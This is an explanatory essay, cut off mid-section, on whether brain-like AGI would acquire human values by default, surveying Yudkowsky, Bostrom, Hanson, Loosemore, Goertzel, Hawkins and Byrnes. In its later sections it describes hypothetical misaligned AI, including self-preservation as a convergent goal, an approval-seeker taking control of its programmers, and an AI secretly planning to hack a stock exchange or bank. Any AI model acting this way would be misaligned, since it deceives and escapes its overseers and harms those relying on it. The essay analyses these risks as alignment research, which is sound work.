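# Would a brain-like AGI architecture share human values by default?

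## The question, and Yudkowsky's case against expecting humanlike minds

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that could learn and do the full range of mental work that people do. A brain-like AGI would do this using the human brain's principles of learning and thinking. Researchers who expect somebody to build one disagree about what it would value. Some think a machine that learns as people do, especially one that grows up among people, would end up with roughly human values and care about things like compassion, fairness and attachment to others for their own sake. Others trace those values to specific machinery that evolution built into the human brain, and expect a brain-like AGI to lack them unless its designers supply that machinery.

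If brain-like learning produces human values by default, then imitating the brain is a fairly safe way to build AGI. Otherwise, a company could reproduce everything that makes people clever and end up with a system that is indifferent to whether anyone, including its programmers, lives or dies.

### What "brain-like" can mean

The word covers at least three different projects, and the prospects for human values differ a lot between them.

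Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular person's brain and simulating it in detail on a computer. The result is often called an upload or an "em", and the obvious source of its values is the person who was scanned. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists this kind of inheritance as one way to predict what an advanced AI will want, but he warns that the uploading process or later upgrades could corrupt the inherited goals.

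Neuromorphic AI uses some of the brain's structures or mechanisms, which its builders may not fully understand. It is not modeled on any particular person's brain. Whether it has anything like human values depends on which parts the builders copied and what they replaced the rest with.

Brain-like AGI in the strict sense is a new system that uses the brain's learning principles to learn from scratch, without any person's memories, but usage varies. Daniel Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, contrasts whole brain emulation with AGI built from the ground up and with "neuromorphic AGI", meaning AGI loosely based on the brain's principles. That label could cover both a partial imitation of brain structures and a new system that learns as the brain does. The distinction is useful because a team could fully understand how the brain learns without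 knowing why people feel guilty.

### Rewards, goals and intelligence

The reward function is the first place to look for the source of a learning machine's values. It scores what happens as good or bad, and so shapes what the system comes to want. In humans, innate drives play this role, making pain bad and eating when hungry good. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), argues that all human desires, including the wish for justice, come directly or indirectly from such drives. He adds that a brain-like AGI's source code would have a slot for a reward function, where its programmers could put whatever they liked. Leaving the slot empty would not give the AGI human values. If the game-playing program MuZero always received a reward of zero, it would produce random outputs forever and never come to want justice.

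According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence itself could not supply the missing values. In Bostrom's formulation, nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a very skilled planner could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows some exceptions, since a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns only which goals are possible, not which are easy to build or likely to turn up. In its weakest form it attracts little opposition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher whose arguments take up most of what follows, challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which steps of the case for AI risk he rejected. Caplan (2016) readily agreed that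 AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of Yudkowsky's wording of the thesis too full of jargon to judge.

Instrumental convergence is the companion claim that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. An agent with almost any plan for the future is more likely to carry it out if it still exists, still has the same goal and has plenty of resources. A powerful AI could therefore be dangerous merely because it was indifferent to people. A machine that wanted only paperclips might use the atoms in people's bodies without feeling any hostility towards them. Instrumental convergence also means that some humanlike behaviour is poor evidence of humanlike values. Bostrom observes that people tend to value their own survival for its own sake, whereas an AI might protect itself only because it had to survive to achieve its goal. Byrnes adds that these incentives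 come from preferences about how the world will be in the future, especially the distant future, and that an agent with other kinds of motivation need not have them.

### Why people expect other minds to be human

Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made the classic case against expecting humanlike AI in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argues against anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting a non-human system to think or want as a human would when there is no causal reason for it to do so. He begins with population genetics.

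Suppose a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each of them, independently of the others. Only 1 organism in 1,024 then has all ten, so natural selection can do little with a gene that helps only when the other nine are present. Yudkowsky's essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives a two-gene example, in which gene B confers a 5% advantage, but only on organisms that also carry gene A. B's chance of ever spreading to everyone is roughly twice its average advantage. While 1% of the population has A, that average is 0.05%, and the chance is about 0.1%. If everyone already had A, the chance would be about 10%. Evolution therefore has to make A common before it can build on it.

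Complicated, interdependent machinery must therefore be nearly universal within a sexually reproducing species. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Likewise, people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show these emotions with the same facial expressions. Evolutionary psychologists call this the psychic unity of humankind. The argument allows people to vary widely in how strongly they feel sympathy or anger, but it rules out a population in which some healthy people have all the machinery of sympathy and others have none of its parts.

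People don't notice the traits that all humans share. Anthropologists don't report that a remote tribe tells stories and breathes air. Because every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human, people evolved to predict others by imagining themselves in the other's place. This works well as long as the other mind has the same machinery, but otherwise it yields confident predictions with no basis. Yudkowsky's example is Agent Smith, the artificial intelligence in *The Matrix*, who is cool and impassive at first but makes the human facial expression for disgust as he tells a prisoner how humanity disgusts him.

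Some experimental evidence supports this. Yudkowsky's chapter cites a 1996 study by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, whose subjects said they believed God could be in many places and attend to many things at once. When the same people retold stories about God rescuing the drowning, they described him as being in one place and doing one task after another. Barrett and Keil gave another group the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, with sensors covering the whole earth, and these subjects made the same mistake, though significantly less often. The study suggests that sincerely believing a machine is unlike a person does little to stop someone from imagining it as one. But it tested how people picture stories, so it can't show that any particular forecast about AI is wrong.

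Yudkowsky's best-known illustration comes from the covers of old science-fiction magazines, where a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. He doubts that the artist ever asked why a giant insect with its own evolutionary history would find her attractive. The artist treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, like her height, that didn't depend on the monster's mind. In his 2006 draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky also imagines the artist replying that an advanced alien would discover that human skin is softer than shell and re-engineer itself to prefer it. But an alien that likes shells has no reason to want that change unless it already has something like human taste. The same problem faces any prediction that a clever enough AGI would arrive at human values by reflection, because its wish to revise its goals in a human direction would also need a source.

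The chapter then describes a map of all possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny circle in one corner, inside a slightly larger circle for all biological life, and the rest of the map is open to artificial minds. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Bostrom argues that an evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and perhaps its offspring, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

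The size of a region on the map of possible minds doesn't show how likely engineers are to build a mind there, and Yudkowsky is more careful on this point than some summaries of him. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), he considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one has some property has as many chances to be true. He advises distrusting both "all minds do this" and "no mind does this", and asking what a particular mind's makeup would cause it to do.

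Designers who accept this argument might try to build the right emotions in. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that simple machines should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that engineers should then wire the result into more powerful machines as an innate love of people. Yudkowsky objects that several different concepts can fit the same training examples. A network that has learned to tell smiles from frowns might also count a microscopic picture of a smiley face as a smile, and a superintelligence whose values came from that network could fill the galaxy with such pictures. Nobody would notice the problem during development, because the early machine could find smiles only on people. Hibbard replied that the comparison with an image classifier does not carry over to reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) in general, and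 his own design added a further layer in which people's expressions of agreement train the recognition of happiness. The objection still applies to any plan for a brain-like AGI with humane drives, because a drive needs some way of detecting the thing it is directed at.

### Kind parents and the detached lever

In his essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), Yudkowsky challenged the most intuitive route to humane AI, which is to give it a good upbringing. The title comes from a half-remembered television plot in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can dematerialise and fly straight through asteroids. Their captain pries a lever off the bridge and takes it back to his own ship, which can then dematerialise too. The mistake is to think that the lever alone can do what the machinery connected to it does. Words are like the lever. Writing "apple" to another person works because the reader's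 brain holds everything needed to recognise, handle and taste apples, but a computer's database has no such machinery for the word to activate.

The argument about upbringing starts from biology. An animal that always grows a thick coat needs genes for the coat. An animal that grows one only in cold weather needs those genes, a way to sense cold and a mechanism connecting the two. So the conditional response takes more built-in machinery than the unconditional one. Observers easily assume the opposite because they can see the weather change, while the genes are hidden and constant, so the cold seems to have made the coat.

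Yudkowsky treats culture the same way. Children absorb the customs around them because they have brains that absorb customs. Raising a fish as a Mormon or sending a lizard to college would not have the same effect. The brain's built-in response also doesn't always copy its input. Children who grow up hearing a jumble of half-languages produce a creole, a true language with a grammar the jumble lacked. Soviet schooling failed to produce selfless workers because selflessness is not the human response to any known childhood. Returning kindness for kindness may well be a human response, and game theory can explain it, but natural selection built that response into the brain too.

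Yudkowsky argues that loving parents influence a human child by acting on psychological mechanisms that evolved over millions of years. An AI of unspecified design lacks those mechanisms. If it wants only to maximise the number of paperclips, he writes, it will want the same after a loving childhood. He adds that it would be easier to program an AI to be kind than to program it to become kind when treated kindly, so designers who can't do the first shouldn't rely on the second.

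That last step is the weakest, because it relies on programmers writing each response by hand, which is not how a learning system gets its behaviour. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a general ability can be easier to specify than a restricted one. For example, it takes less to specify a creature that can multiply every pair of numbers than one that can multiply every pair except 6 and 13. A general learner might therefore respond to its surroundings in countless ways that nobody designed individually. A narrower claim survives this objection, which is that a general learner could know all about kindness, and predict kind people very well, without having anything in it that makes kindness a goal.

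In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson accepted that nobody should treat an AI program as a human child, and asked whether he and Yudkowsky could also agree that the state of a "grown" AI would depend on the environment in which people "raised" it. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that the grown AI would depend on how its makers had programmed the child AI to depend on its environment. This concession implies that upbringing can matter a great deal, and that for a machine with the relevant human machinery it could matter in much the way it does for children.

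### The argument restated for trained systems

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with an online supplement that answers readers' questions. One entry, *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, repeats the case against relying on upbringing almost unchanged. It argues that babies' brains are not blank slates, that how people respond to an education depends on how human brains work, and that the Soviet Union failed to create the New Soviet Man. Some children learn cruelty and others learn kindness, but human brains are predisposed to both, and an AI with a different architecture and origin need not be predisposed to either.

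By then, however, the leading AI systems were large language models, which learn by imitating huge amounts of human writing and often sound humane. The supplement argues in a footnote that imitating a trait is different from having it, just as an AI that imitates a drunk does not become drunk. This is a sound warning against inferring a system's goals from kind words alone, but a weaker argument that the kindness must be absent. Drunkenness is a chemical state, so writing slurred text can't produce it. But a value is at least partly a matter of what a system reliably chooses, and training does change what systems choose.

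Another entry, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that a machine must be cold, blind and rigid. In 1989 the chess champion Garry Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him, and in 1997 he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue. A human player with no love of chess and no wish to prove himself would play much worse, but Deep Blue had neither motive and found winning moves another way. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject anthropomorphic arguments for their own side, such as the idea that AIs will turn on humanity because they resent working unpaid. They advise looking at how a given AI is made and how it behaves.

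Following that advice for a brain-like AGI raises questions these arguments can't settle. Deep Blue could do without human motives because it worked so differently from a human player, but a machine that thinks the way people do might need them. According to *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, people form a natural class because they share one brain architecture, and a brain-like AGI would share some of that architecture by design. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel would object that engineers who copy the brain are not choosing a design at random from all possible minds. The ten-gene argument even gives optimists some support, because if nearly every human brain contains the machinery behind sympathy, a complete enough copy of almost any brain will include it. But an AGI project may not need a complete copy. Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that supply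 the innate drives, and a team that wanted only the intelligence might copy the learning parts and leave out the drives.

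## Copying a brain or raising a machine: Hanson, Bostrom, Loosemore and Goertzel

Copying a whole brain would avoid this problem, because nobody would have to know which parts supply the values. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared it to porting a program to a new computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as she understands the language it is written in. Suppose neuroscientists had good models of small brain units, such as synapses or single cells, and could record the state and connections of every unit in one person's brain. They could then build software that responded to the same inputs with the same outputs, even if they had little idea of how the brain works on any larger scale. The upload would act like the original person, with the same kindness and the same grudges.

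Hanson expected that most brain models that weren't quite good enough, and got details like the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong, would go mad or attempt suicide. So even a copied brain would keep human values only if its builders reproduced the mechanisms of emotion as well as those of thought.

### What competition would do to the copies

Hanson doesn't expect uploads to stay typical of humanity. He imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. She agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living, and the copy can borrow money to buy its hardware. Even a few uploads who reasoned this way would keep copying themselves until lawyers' wages fell close to the lowest any of them would accept. A large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

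Because a copy starts with exactly its parent's values, Darwinian selection would again work fast enough to keep up with a changing world. The values of a few original uploads would soon dominate. These would be the people with the most extreme values, who were capable, would work for very little, and valued life even when it was hard. Investors would speed this up by lending to candidates with extreme and pliable values. Hanson expects selection to favour uploads who see a short-lived copy's end as something like being too drunk to remember a party. The wish for children might be the hardest value to change, but children would be a poor investment.

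In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) worked this out for a whole society. His ems again begin with the mental habits of the people they were copied from. Most wages go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person, and members of these clans are about as elite as billionaires and Olympic gold medallists. Ems perhaps work 12 hours of each subjective day. Because they earn little more than it costs to run them, they move towards the values Hanson associates with farming societies, such as honour, hierarchy, religion and work, and care less about sharing and leisure. Hanson writes on the book's website that ems "reject many of the values we hold dear".

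That may be far from his readers' values, but it is still within the human range. Hanson thinks the brain's complexity will limit what anyone can change. Ems might have less interest in art, sex or parenting, but they probably wouldn't lose any major human capacity, and the features that support social life should be among the last to disappear. Yudkowsky's genetic argument supports this view, since selection among scanned people could strengthen or weaken sympathy but couldn't easily remove it, at least until engineers learn to redesign brains.

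Bryan Caplan thought the outcome would be worse. In a 2016 Econlib post criticising Hanson's book, he argued that selection would favour the most "robot-like" humans. In a second Econlib post a month later, he predicted that most ems would be "effectively slaves with little human personality", because most people wouldn't regard ems as human and people would at first control both which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. Hanson allows in his book that em slavery is possible but argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from it. Both arguments can hold even if the first ems have only human motives. Selection by owners for docility and selection by the market for productivity would favour different people, but neither gives a reason to copy compassionate people except where compassion is profitable.

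Bostrom considers a longer run in which even the human starting point might disappear. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 18*, his book *Superintelligence* (2014) suggests that artificial minds might eventually have no conscious experience, if experience turned out not to be the most effective way to earn wages. Hanson tells people who find his future distasteful that parents sometimes disown children for betraying their values, but should first try hard to see things from the children's point of view. He is advising them on how to judge the change in values, and he concedes that it will happen.

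### How an attempt to copy a brain could produce something else

Bostrom also doubts that a faithful copy would come first. *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (Bostrom, 2014) describes how technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and feed the slices through an array of microscopes. Software would trace the connections in the images, and researchers would combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves. If the copy were accurate enough, it would keep the original person's beliefs, desires and personality. But Bostrom thinks a cruder technology would probably arrive earlier and produce "a distorted human-ish mind", and that the work would probably lead to neuromorphic AI even before that.

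A half-finished emulation project would already have revealed some of the brain's methods, and anyone who wanted only the intelligence could use them without finishing the copy. According to Bostrom, neuroscientists already knew that the brain is a neural network, learns by reinforcement, and handles perception in a hierarchy. A few more such principles might be enough for somebody to piece together a working AI. But none of the principles he lists specifies what people find rewarding, so an engineer could choose any reward function, no matter who had donated the brain.

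Bostrom also dislikes neuromorphic AI because its builders could succeed without understanding it. He ranks it as the least safe of the three routes to AGI that Eth compares, but thinks it could well arrive first. In a passage quoted in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a reader's notes on his book, he judges it fairly likely that AI will arrive before emulation even if emulation advances swiftly, because of neuromorphic AIs "based on partial emulations". Someone who funds emulation research because emulations would have human values might therefore hasten a system without them. Bostrom's argument doesn't show that a neuromorphic AI must lack human values, since its builders might happen to copy some of the emotional machinery too.

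Timing matters for Hanson too, because his scenario needs emulations to arrive well before other human-level AI. In a talk on his book, he said that researchers with at least 20 years in the field typically estimated that it had moved 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in that time, which implied another two to four centuries. AI has since advanced far faster than that. Emulation still has advocates, including the Foresight Institute, which presents it as a possible aid to aligning AI with human values but calls it "a theoretical construct". With AI advancing faster than expected and emulation still theoretical, it matters more whether a machine could acquire human values from people without being a copy of one.

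### Loosemore and the machine that knows better

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College, thought that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to act on what people meant. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) attacked scenarios in which an AI with benevolent instructions does something monstrous. In one, from Yudkowsky's institute, a superintelligence told to maximise human happiness rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore wrote that we would doubt the sanity of anyone who seriously proposed this, so he found it odd to call a machine that proposed it superintelligent.

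A Facebook exchange that Goertzel quoted in a November 2015 essay for the IEET (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) illustrates the argument better than the paper does. Kaj Sotala, summarising Loosemore's view as he understood it, imagined a programmer giving an AI harder and harder requests. The AI puts a red block on a green one, turns off the lights and writes a sonnet. When the programmer suggests changing "a summer's day" in the first line to "a spring day", the AI points out that it wouldn't scan. If the same AI then responded to a request to maximise human happiness by putting everyone on dopamine drips, it would be ignoring the kind of context it had been using all along, so it should have failed some of the earlier tests.

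Loosemore argued from how such an AI would have behaved earlier in its development. If it could fully understand that the drip plan contradicts nearly everything people mean by happiness, and carry it out anyway because its planning module rated it best, it would have behaved this way from the start. Asked to stack blocks, it would write a sonnet. When the programmer objected, it would agree that sonnets have nothing to do with stacking blocks, but keep writing because its module had rated the sonnet plan best. Loosemore concluded that such a machine would never become powerful enough to worry about.

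Loosemore traces the mistake to what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, the assumption that an AI which has reached a conclusion can't consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong. He argues that a superintelligence would know that its abstract concepts have blurry edges, that its probabilities contain errors and that limited computing power forces it to cut its searches short. If its programmers told it that the drip plan must come from a design error, it ought to take them seriously. Loosemore also predicted that a badly designed AI would notice the contradiction and rebuild itself to be safe. In the reworded version of the paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he says only that it would become less unstable and "(probably) safer".

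This argument conflates doubt about reasoning with doubt about goals. A machine that distrusts its own reasoning has grounds to recheck whether dopamine drips would raise the quantity it is trying to maximise, but it has no reason to think that the quantity itself is wrong unless it already aims to do what its programmers meant.

Loosemore's opponents had argued before the paper appeared that an AI can know what people want without wanting it. Programmers have to give a machine its goals early on, when neither they nor the machine understands human values very well, and nothing guarantees that its later understanding will correct those goals. They could tell it to adopt humane values once it was clever enough to work out what those are, but they would have to write that instruction with the same imperfect understanding. Similarly, most of us know why natural selection gave us a taste for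 sugar, but knowing this doesn't make us want only as much as would have helped our ancestors.

The sonnet story also reveals only flaws that show up in ordinary tasks. A machine that cared only about its programmers' approval would stack the blocks, turn off the lights and write a good sonnet, because each would earn it approval. It would act against its programmers' wishes only once it found an easier way to get their approval, such as taking control of them.

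Loosemore's argument about architecture is stronger. He thinks the frightening scenarios assume a logic engine with explicit goal statements and a number to maximise. His alternative, "swarm relaxation", is a system in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Such a system would manage its goals with the same machinery it uses for thinking, so everything it knew about a situation would affect what it tried to do. If one network interprets both "make people happy" and everything else it hears, then it should interpret its instructions better as its understanding improves. Language models, which take instructions in ordinary English, are closer to this design than to the logic engine. But Loosemore doesn't say what would make the system act on its instructions as it understands them.

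Loosemore says that about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences already exist, namely human beings, and no human-level logic engines. But all seven billion also have human drives, so the count doesn't show whether any decency they have comes from how they think or from what they feel. Loosemore insists that his case requires no assumptions about machines sharing human morality. If he is right, the result is an AGI that does what people mean, which would be very valuable but isn't the same as an AGI that cares about them.

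### Goertzel's argument that sincerity is cheaper

Goertzel admits in the IEET essay that he doesn't fully follow Loosemore's reasoning, but he shares the intuition and tries to turn it into a claim about values. His Value Learning Thesis concerns a system whose general intelligence grows from below the human level up to it. As it grows, people teach it some variety of human values with reasonable consistency and thoroughness, both in the abstract and through its own dealings with humans in real situations. It has little computing power beyond the minimum it needs to do what its teachers ask. Goertzel thinks such a system, once it reaches human-level intelligence, will very likely act and judge people's actions in basic accordance with human values.

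Human values form a tangled network of judgments that depend on one another and on culture. Yudkowsky and Bostrom conclude from this complexity that an arbitrary mind is unlikely to have human values. Goertzel accepts that, but adds that the same complexity makes the values much easier for a learner with few resources to have than to fake. Liars have to work to keep their stories consistent, and people who immerse themselves in a foreign culture very often end up adopting it sincerely.

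But a machine that seeks approval could be neither sincere nor a liar. It has no deception to maintain, because during its education good behaviour really is the best way to get what it wants. It needs a detailed model of what people value, but so does any system that works closely with people, and its own simple goal requires almost no extra computation. It might well need less computing power than a machine that held the whole network of human values as its own goals, so the condition about computing power doesn't rule it out and may even favour it.

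The example of foreign cultures is open to the objection in Yudkowsky's *Detached Lever Fallacy*, because newcomers already have human social instincts, including the wish for acceptance. Goertzel says his thesis applies to human children as well as to most realistic AGIs, but children have those instincts too, and he doesn't list them among the thesis's conditions.

Goertzel grants that the thesis may be truer of some cognitive architectures than of others, and doesn't find it "utterly implausible" that it holds only for certain ones. His example of a helpful mechanism is mirror neurons, cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another animal do the same thing. He thinks they show that the brain saves resources by simulating other minds with the same machinery that runs its own, and he argues that this works much more easily in a creature that shares the values of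 those it simulates.

If that is right, mirroring helps a machine that already resembles people. An AGI with very different motives would predict people badly by imagining itself in their place, just as people go wrong when they imagine aliens, and it would do better to build a separate model of them. Shared values may therefore make mirroring easier, but that doesn't mean mirroring produces them. Goertzel sensibly concludes that researchers should find out which architectures learn values most reliably and favour those. This is a weaker claim than saying that a good upbringing would be enough for whatever architecture they built.

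### Values that keep changing

Even if teaching works, Goertzel doesn't expect the AGI's values to stay the same. His Value Evolution Thesis starts with an AGI that really has human values and wouldn't abandon them if free to. It improves itself cautiously, studying each change beforehand and reversing the ones that turn out badly. It also accepts "substrate independence", the idea that a mind's patterns matter, not the material it runs on. The thesis is that the range of minds likely to descend from this AGI will closely resemble the range likely to descend from people who share its values and upgrade themselves just as cautiously.

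In both cases Goertzel expects the descendants' values to differ radically from today's. Each version might find the next one acceptable, but the first would find the last outrageous or incomprehensible. This doesn't worry him, because he thinks today's values would look obsolete in a thousand years even without AGI. He suspects very intelligent minds may converge on "Joy, Growth and Choice", but warns that these values are abstract enough to cover many ways of life that people today would find abhorrent. He calls the arrangement an unusual kind of "human-friendliness" and the only kind people can sensibly ask for.

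Goertzel considers the possibility that small initial differences between people and AGIs might grow until their descendants had little in common. He answers that such chaos would also drive different groups of humans apart, so the ranges of possible human and AGI descendants would both be very wide. But two wide ranges need not overlap, so the descendants could still have little in common. Goertzel admits that both of his theses are vague and only very weakly justified, though he says the same of Bostrom's.

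This is also in some tension with his other work from that year. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) disputes that advanced AIs would generally try to preserve themselves and their goals. He argues that the winners of a struggle among powerful AGIs would be those willing to create the strongest possible successors without caring whether these resembled them. He doesn't think such a struggle very likely. If it happened, though, AGIs that improved themselves as carefully as his Value Evolution Thesis requires would be at a disadvantage, much like uploads who are reluctant to copy themselves in Hanson's labour market.

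### Mind children

The review's best-known objection is to the way Yudkowsky's circle talked about random minds. Goertzel agrees that human-friendly minds are probably a small fraction of all possible minds, and that one picked at random might well not care about people. But he argues that "an artificial mind engineered and taught by humans is not random", and neither are its descendants. He responds similarly to the orthogonality thesis. The laws of thermodynamics allow someone's head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken, he notes, but nobody worries about that happening. He wants to know which goals are likely to accompany which kinds of intelligence in practice.

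Engineers won't pick AGI designs at random, but that doesn't tell us which designs they will favor. They will choose ones that work and that somebody wants to pay for, and these will have human values only if the values come with the design or someone adds them. Goertzel's forecast is less reassuring than his tone. He agrees with Bostrom that a human-level AGI with human-friendly goals, left free to modify itself, would very probably stop pursuing those goals eventually. He disagrees mainly about whether this would be likely to lead to human extinction.

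Ten years later, Goertzel made the same case against Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025). He describes future AGIs as our "mind children", which will start out with some version of a human value system and the purpose of serving at least some humans. This assumes much of what he wants to show, since the dispute is largely about whether anyone knows how to give an AGI such a value system.

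He does offer new evidence that intelligence and values go together. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and tend to be more compassionate. Humans extend compassion more widely than most other mammals because, he says, their intelligence lets them empathise with creatures unlike themselves. But mammals also differ from reptiles in that mothers nurse their young and have evolved drives to care for them, so the comparison can't separate the effect of intelligence from that of parental instinct. The human case is more persuasive as evidence that intelligence can extend existing sympathy to more creatures.

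Goertzel's other evidence is that developers can meaningfully influence language models' behaviour through training, which he takes as a hint that value learning is tractable. This is fair evidence against the view that nobody can instil anything like values in a machine. It does little to undermine the orthogonality thesis, because if training can push a model towards kindness, different training can presumably push a similar model the other way. Goertzel also doubts that larger language models will become AGI. He is building his own system, Hyperon, on a different architecture, partly because he wants an AGI capable of self-understanding and moral agency, though he says even this wouldn't guarantee its safety.

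## A designed cortex with designed drives: Hawkins, LeCun and Byrnes

Goertzel wanted people to teach an AGI human values. Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer turned neuroscientist, thinks a machine can be intelligent without having any values of its own. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he proposes copying the principles of the neocortex, the brain's wrinkled outer sheet, which he regards as the organ of intelligence. He calls the rest of the brain the "old brain" and thinks AGI engineers can ignore most of it.

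Hawkins considers this feasible because he believes the whole neocortex runs a single learning algorithm. Its circuits look much the same in the regions for vision, touch and language, and blind people use their visual cortex for other purposes. The neocortex also expanded within a few million years, which was long enough for evolution to make more copies of a circuit but probably not to produce many new abilities. If he is right, engineers only need to find the algorithm, and the system will learn the rest from experience.

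Hawkins is relaxed about the dangers of AI because he thinks the neocortex learns a model of the world, and a model, like a map, has no goals of its own. On his view, greed and the urge to survive come from the old brain, and a machine would have them only if somebody deliberately put them in. But a neocortex alone would lack compassion for the same reason it lacked greed, so his view gives no reason to expect human values by default.

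### Byrnes's two subsystems

Many neuroscientists would object to the "old brain, new brain" picture. It resembles the triune brain theory of the 1960s and 70s, in which evolution added a mammalian layer and then a rational one on top of a reptile's brain. But the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers, and birds and reptiles have a close relative of the neocortex called the pallium. The neocortex depends on structures that Hawkins assigns to the old brain, such as the thalamus and cerebellum, and these also grew a great deal in human evolution.

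Byrnes thinks Hawkins is right in spirit, but he divides the brain by how each part gets its content rather than by its age. In *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, a chapter of his series on brain-like AGI last revised in January 2026, he assigns more than 90% of the brain to the Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum. These parts "learn from scratch", meaning their outputs are useless at birth and improve with experience. The Steering Subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, makes up the rest. It contains instincts written in the genome and sends the Learning Subsystem rewards and other training signals. Both subsystems have existed in simpler forms since the first vertebrates.

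The division explains how similar learning algorithms can produce very different animals. A squirrel's brainstem might reward its cortex for burying nuts, while a person's rewards high social status. Byrnes argues that intelligence depends mainly on the learning part. As evidence, he notes that the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with that part, makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. These figures suggest where intelligence is located, but they can't show that the region starts out empty.

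Because the cortex learns from scratch, the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent what. Mice flee from an expanding dark shape overhead, which often means a bird is diving at them. Evolution couldn't attach this reaction to particular neurons in the visual cortex, so the brainstem has its own crude detector. This kind of detector can't recognise popularity, but people care about being popular, so some mechanism must connect the Steering Subsystem to what the cortex has learned about other people. Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to code this mechanism.

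Byrnes doubts that AGI developers will wait to find out. To get a working AGI, they will need to give it some drives, probably including curiosity and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to human speech and activity, but it can work without sympathy or guilt. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can master science, carry out elaborate plans, and answer questions about ethics correctly without being moved by it. He admits that they have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. So they show that intelligence doesn't require the usual social instincts, but not that it could develop without any.

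Developers can also invent drives that no animal has had. Byrnes expects that a machine learning researcher asked to build an AI that increases a bank balance would put the balance in its reward function. This would work well until the AI became capable of hacking the bank. He concludes that brain-like AGI will "by default" have radically nonhuman motives. This is a forecast about what researchers will do, and it would be wrong if they worked out the human social instincts first or had to copy them for some other reason.

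### Who writes the Judge?

Hawkins accepts that useful machines need goals. He writes that nobody wants to send robotic construction workers to Mars and find them lying around in the sunlight. To explain motivation, he imagines a conversation in which the old brain is hungry and the neocortex calmly reports two places to find food, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The mention of tigers makes the old brain release hormones that stop the plan to cross the field.

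In his 2021 review of the book, Byrnes turned this conversation into a design for the Mars robot. An artificial neocortex proposes plans, and a component he calls the Judge scores them as good or bad. Nobody plans to build a neocortex by itself, so Hawkins's argument that it would be harmless alone doesn't establish that the robot would be safe. That depends on the Judge, which someone has to write.

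Byrnes assumes that the Judge must be fairly simple, because if it understood the world as well as the neocortex did, it would need motives too, and its designers would again have to work out what those should be. One reader suggested a neural network trained to recognise good plans, which could be complicated without having motives. Byrnes agreed that this was possible, but didn't know what examples anyone would train it on.

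A simple Judge also has to score plans it can't understand. To build a Mars colony, the robot needs an oxygen machine, which needs a gear, which needs a lubricant that is unavailable and that the Judge has no concept of. Byrnes's solution, which he thinks the brain uses too, is to pass scores backwards from a goal to the things needed to reach it. Suppose the Judge already gives the colony a high score. When the neocortex imagines an oxygen machine helping to build the colony, the Judge stores a high score for the pattern of activity that represents the machine. Later it does the same for the gear and then the lubricant.

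This design can go wrong in two ways. The first, which Byrnes calls outer misalignment, is that the Judge's rule differs from what its designers meant. He imagines a machine that runs a company and has a Judge that scores only the share price. The machine makes good decisions for a year or two while secretly working out how to hack the stock exchange and set the price to infinity. Designers could choose a better goal, but simple code for "a colony people can live in" would still be an approximation, and a capable planner might find ways to satisfy the code without building such a colony.

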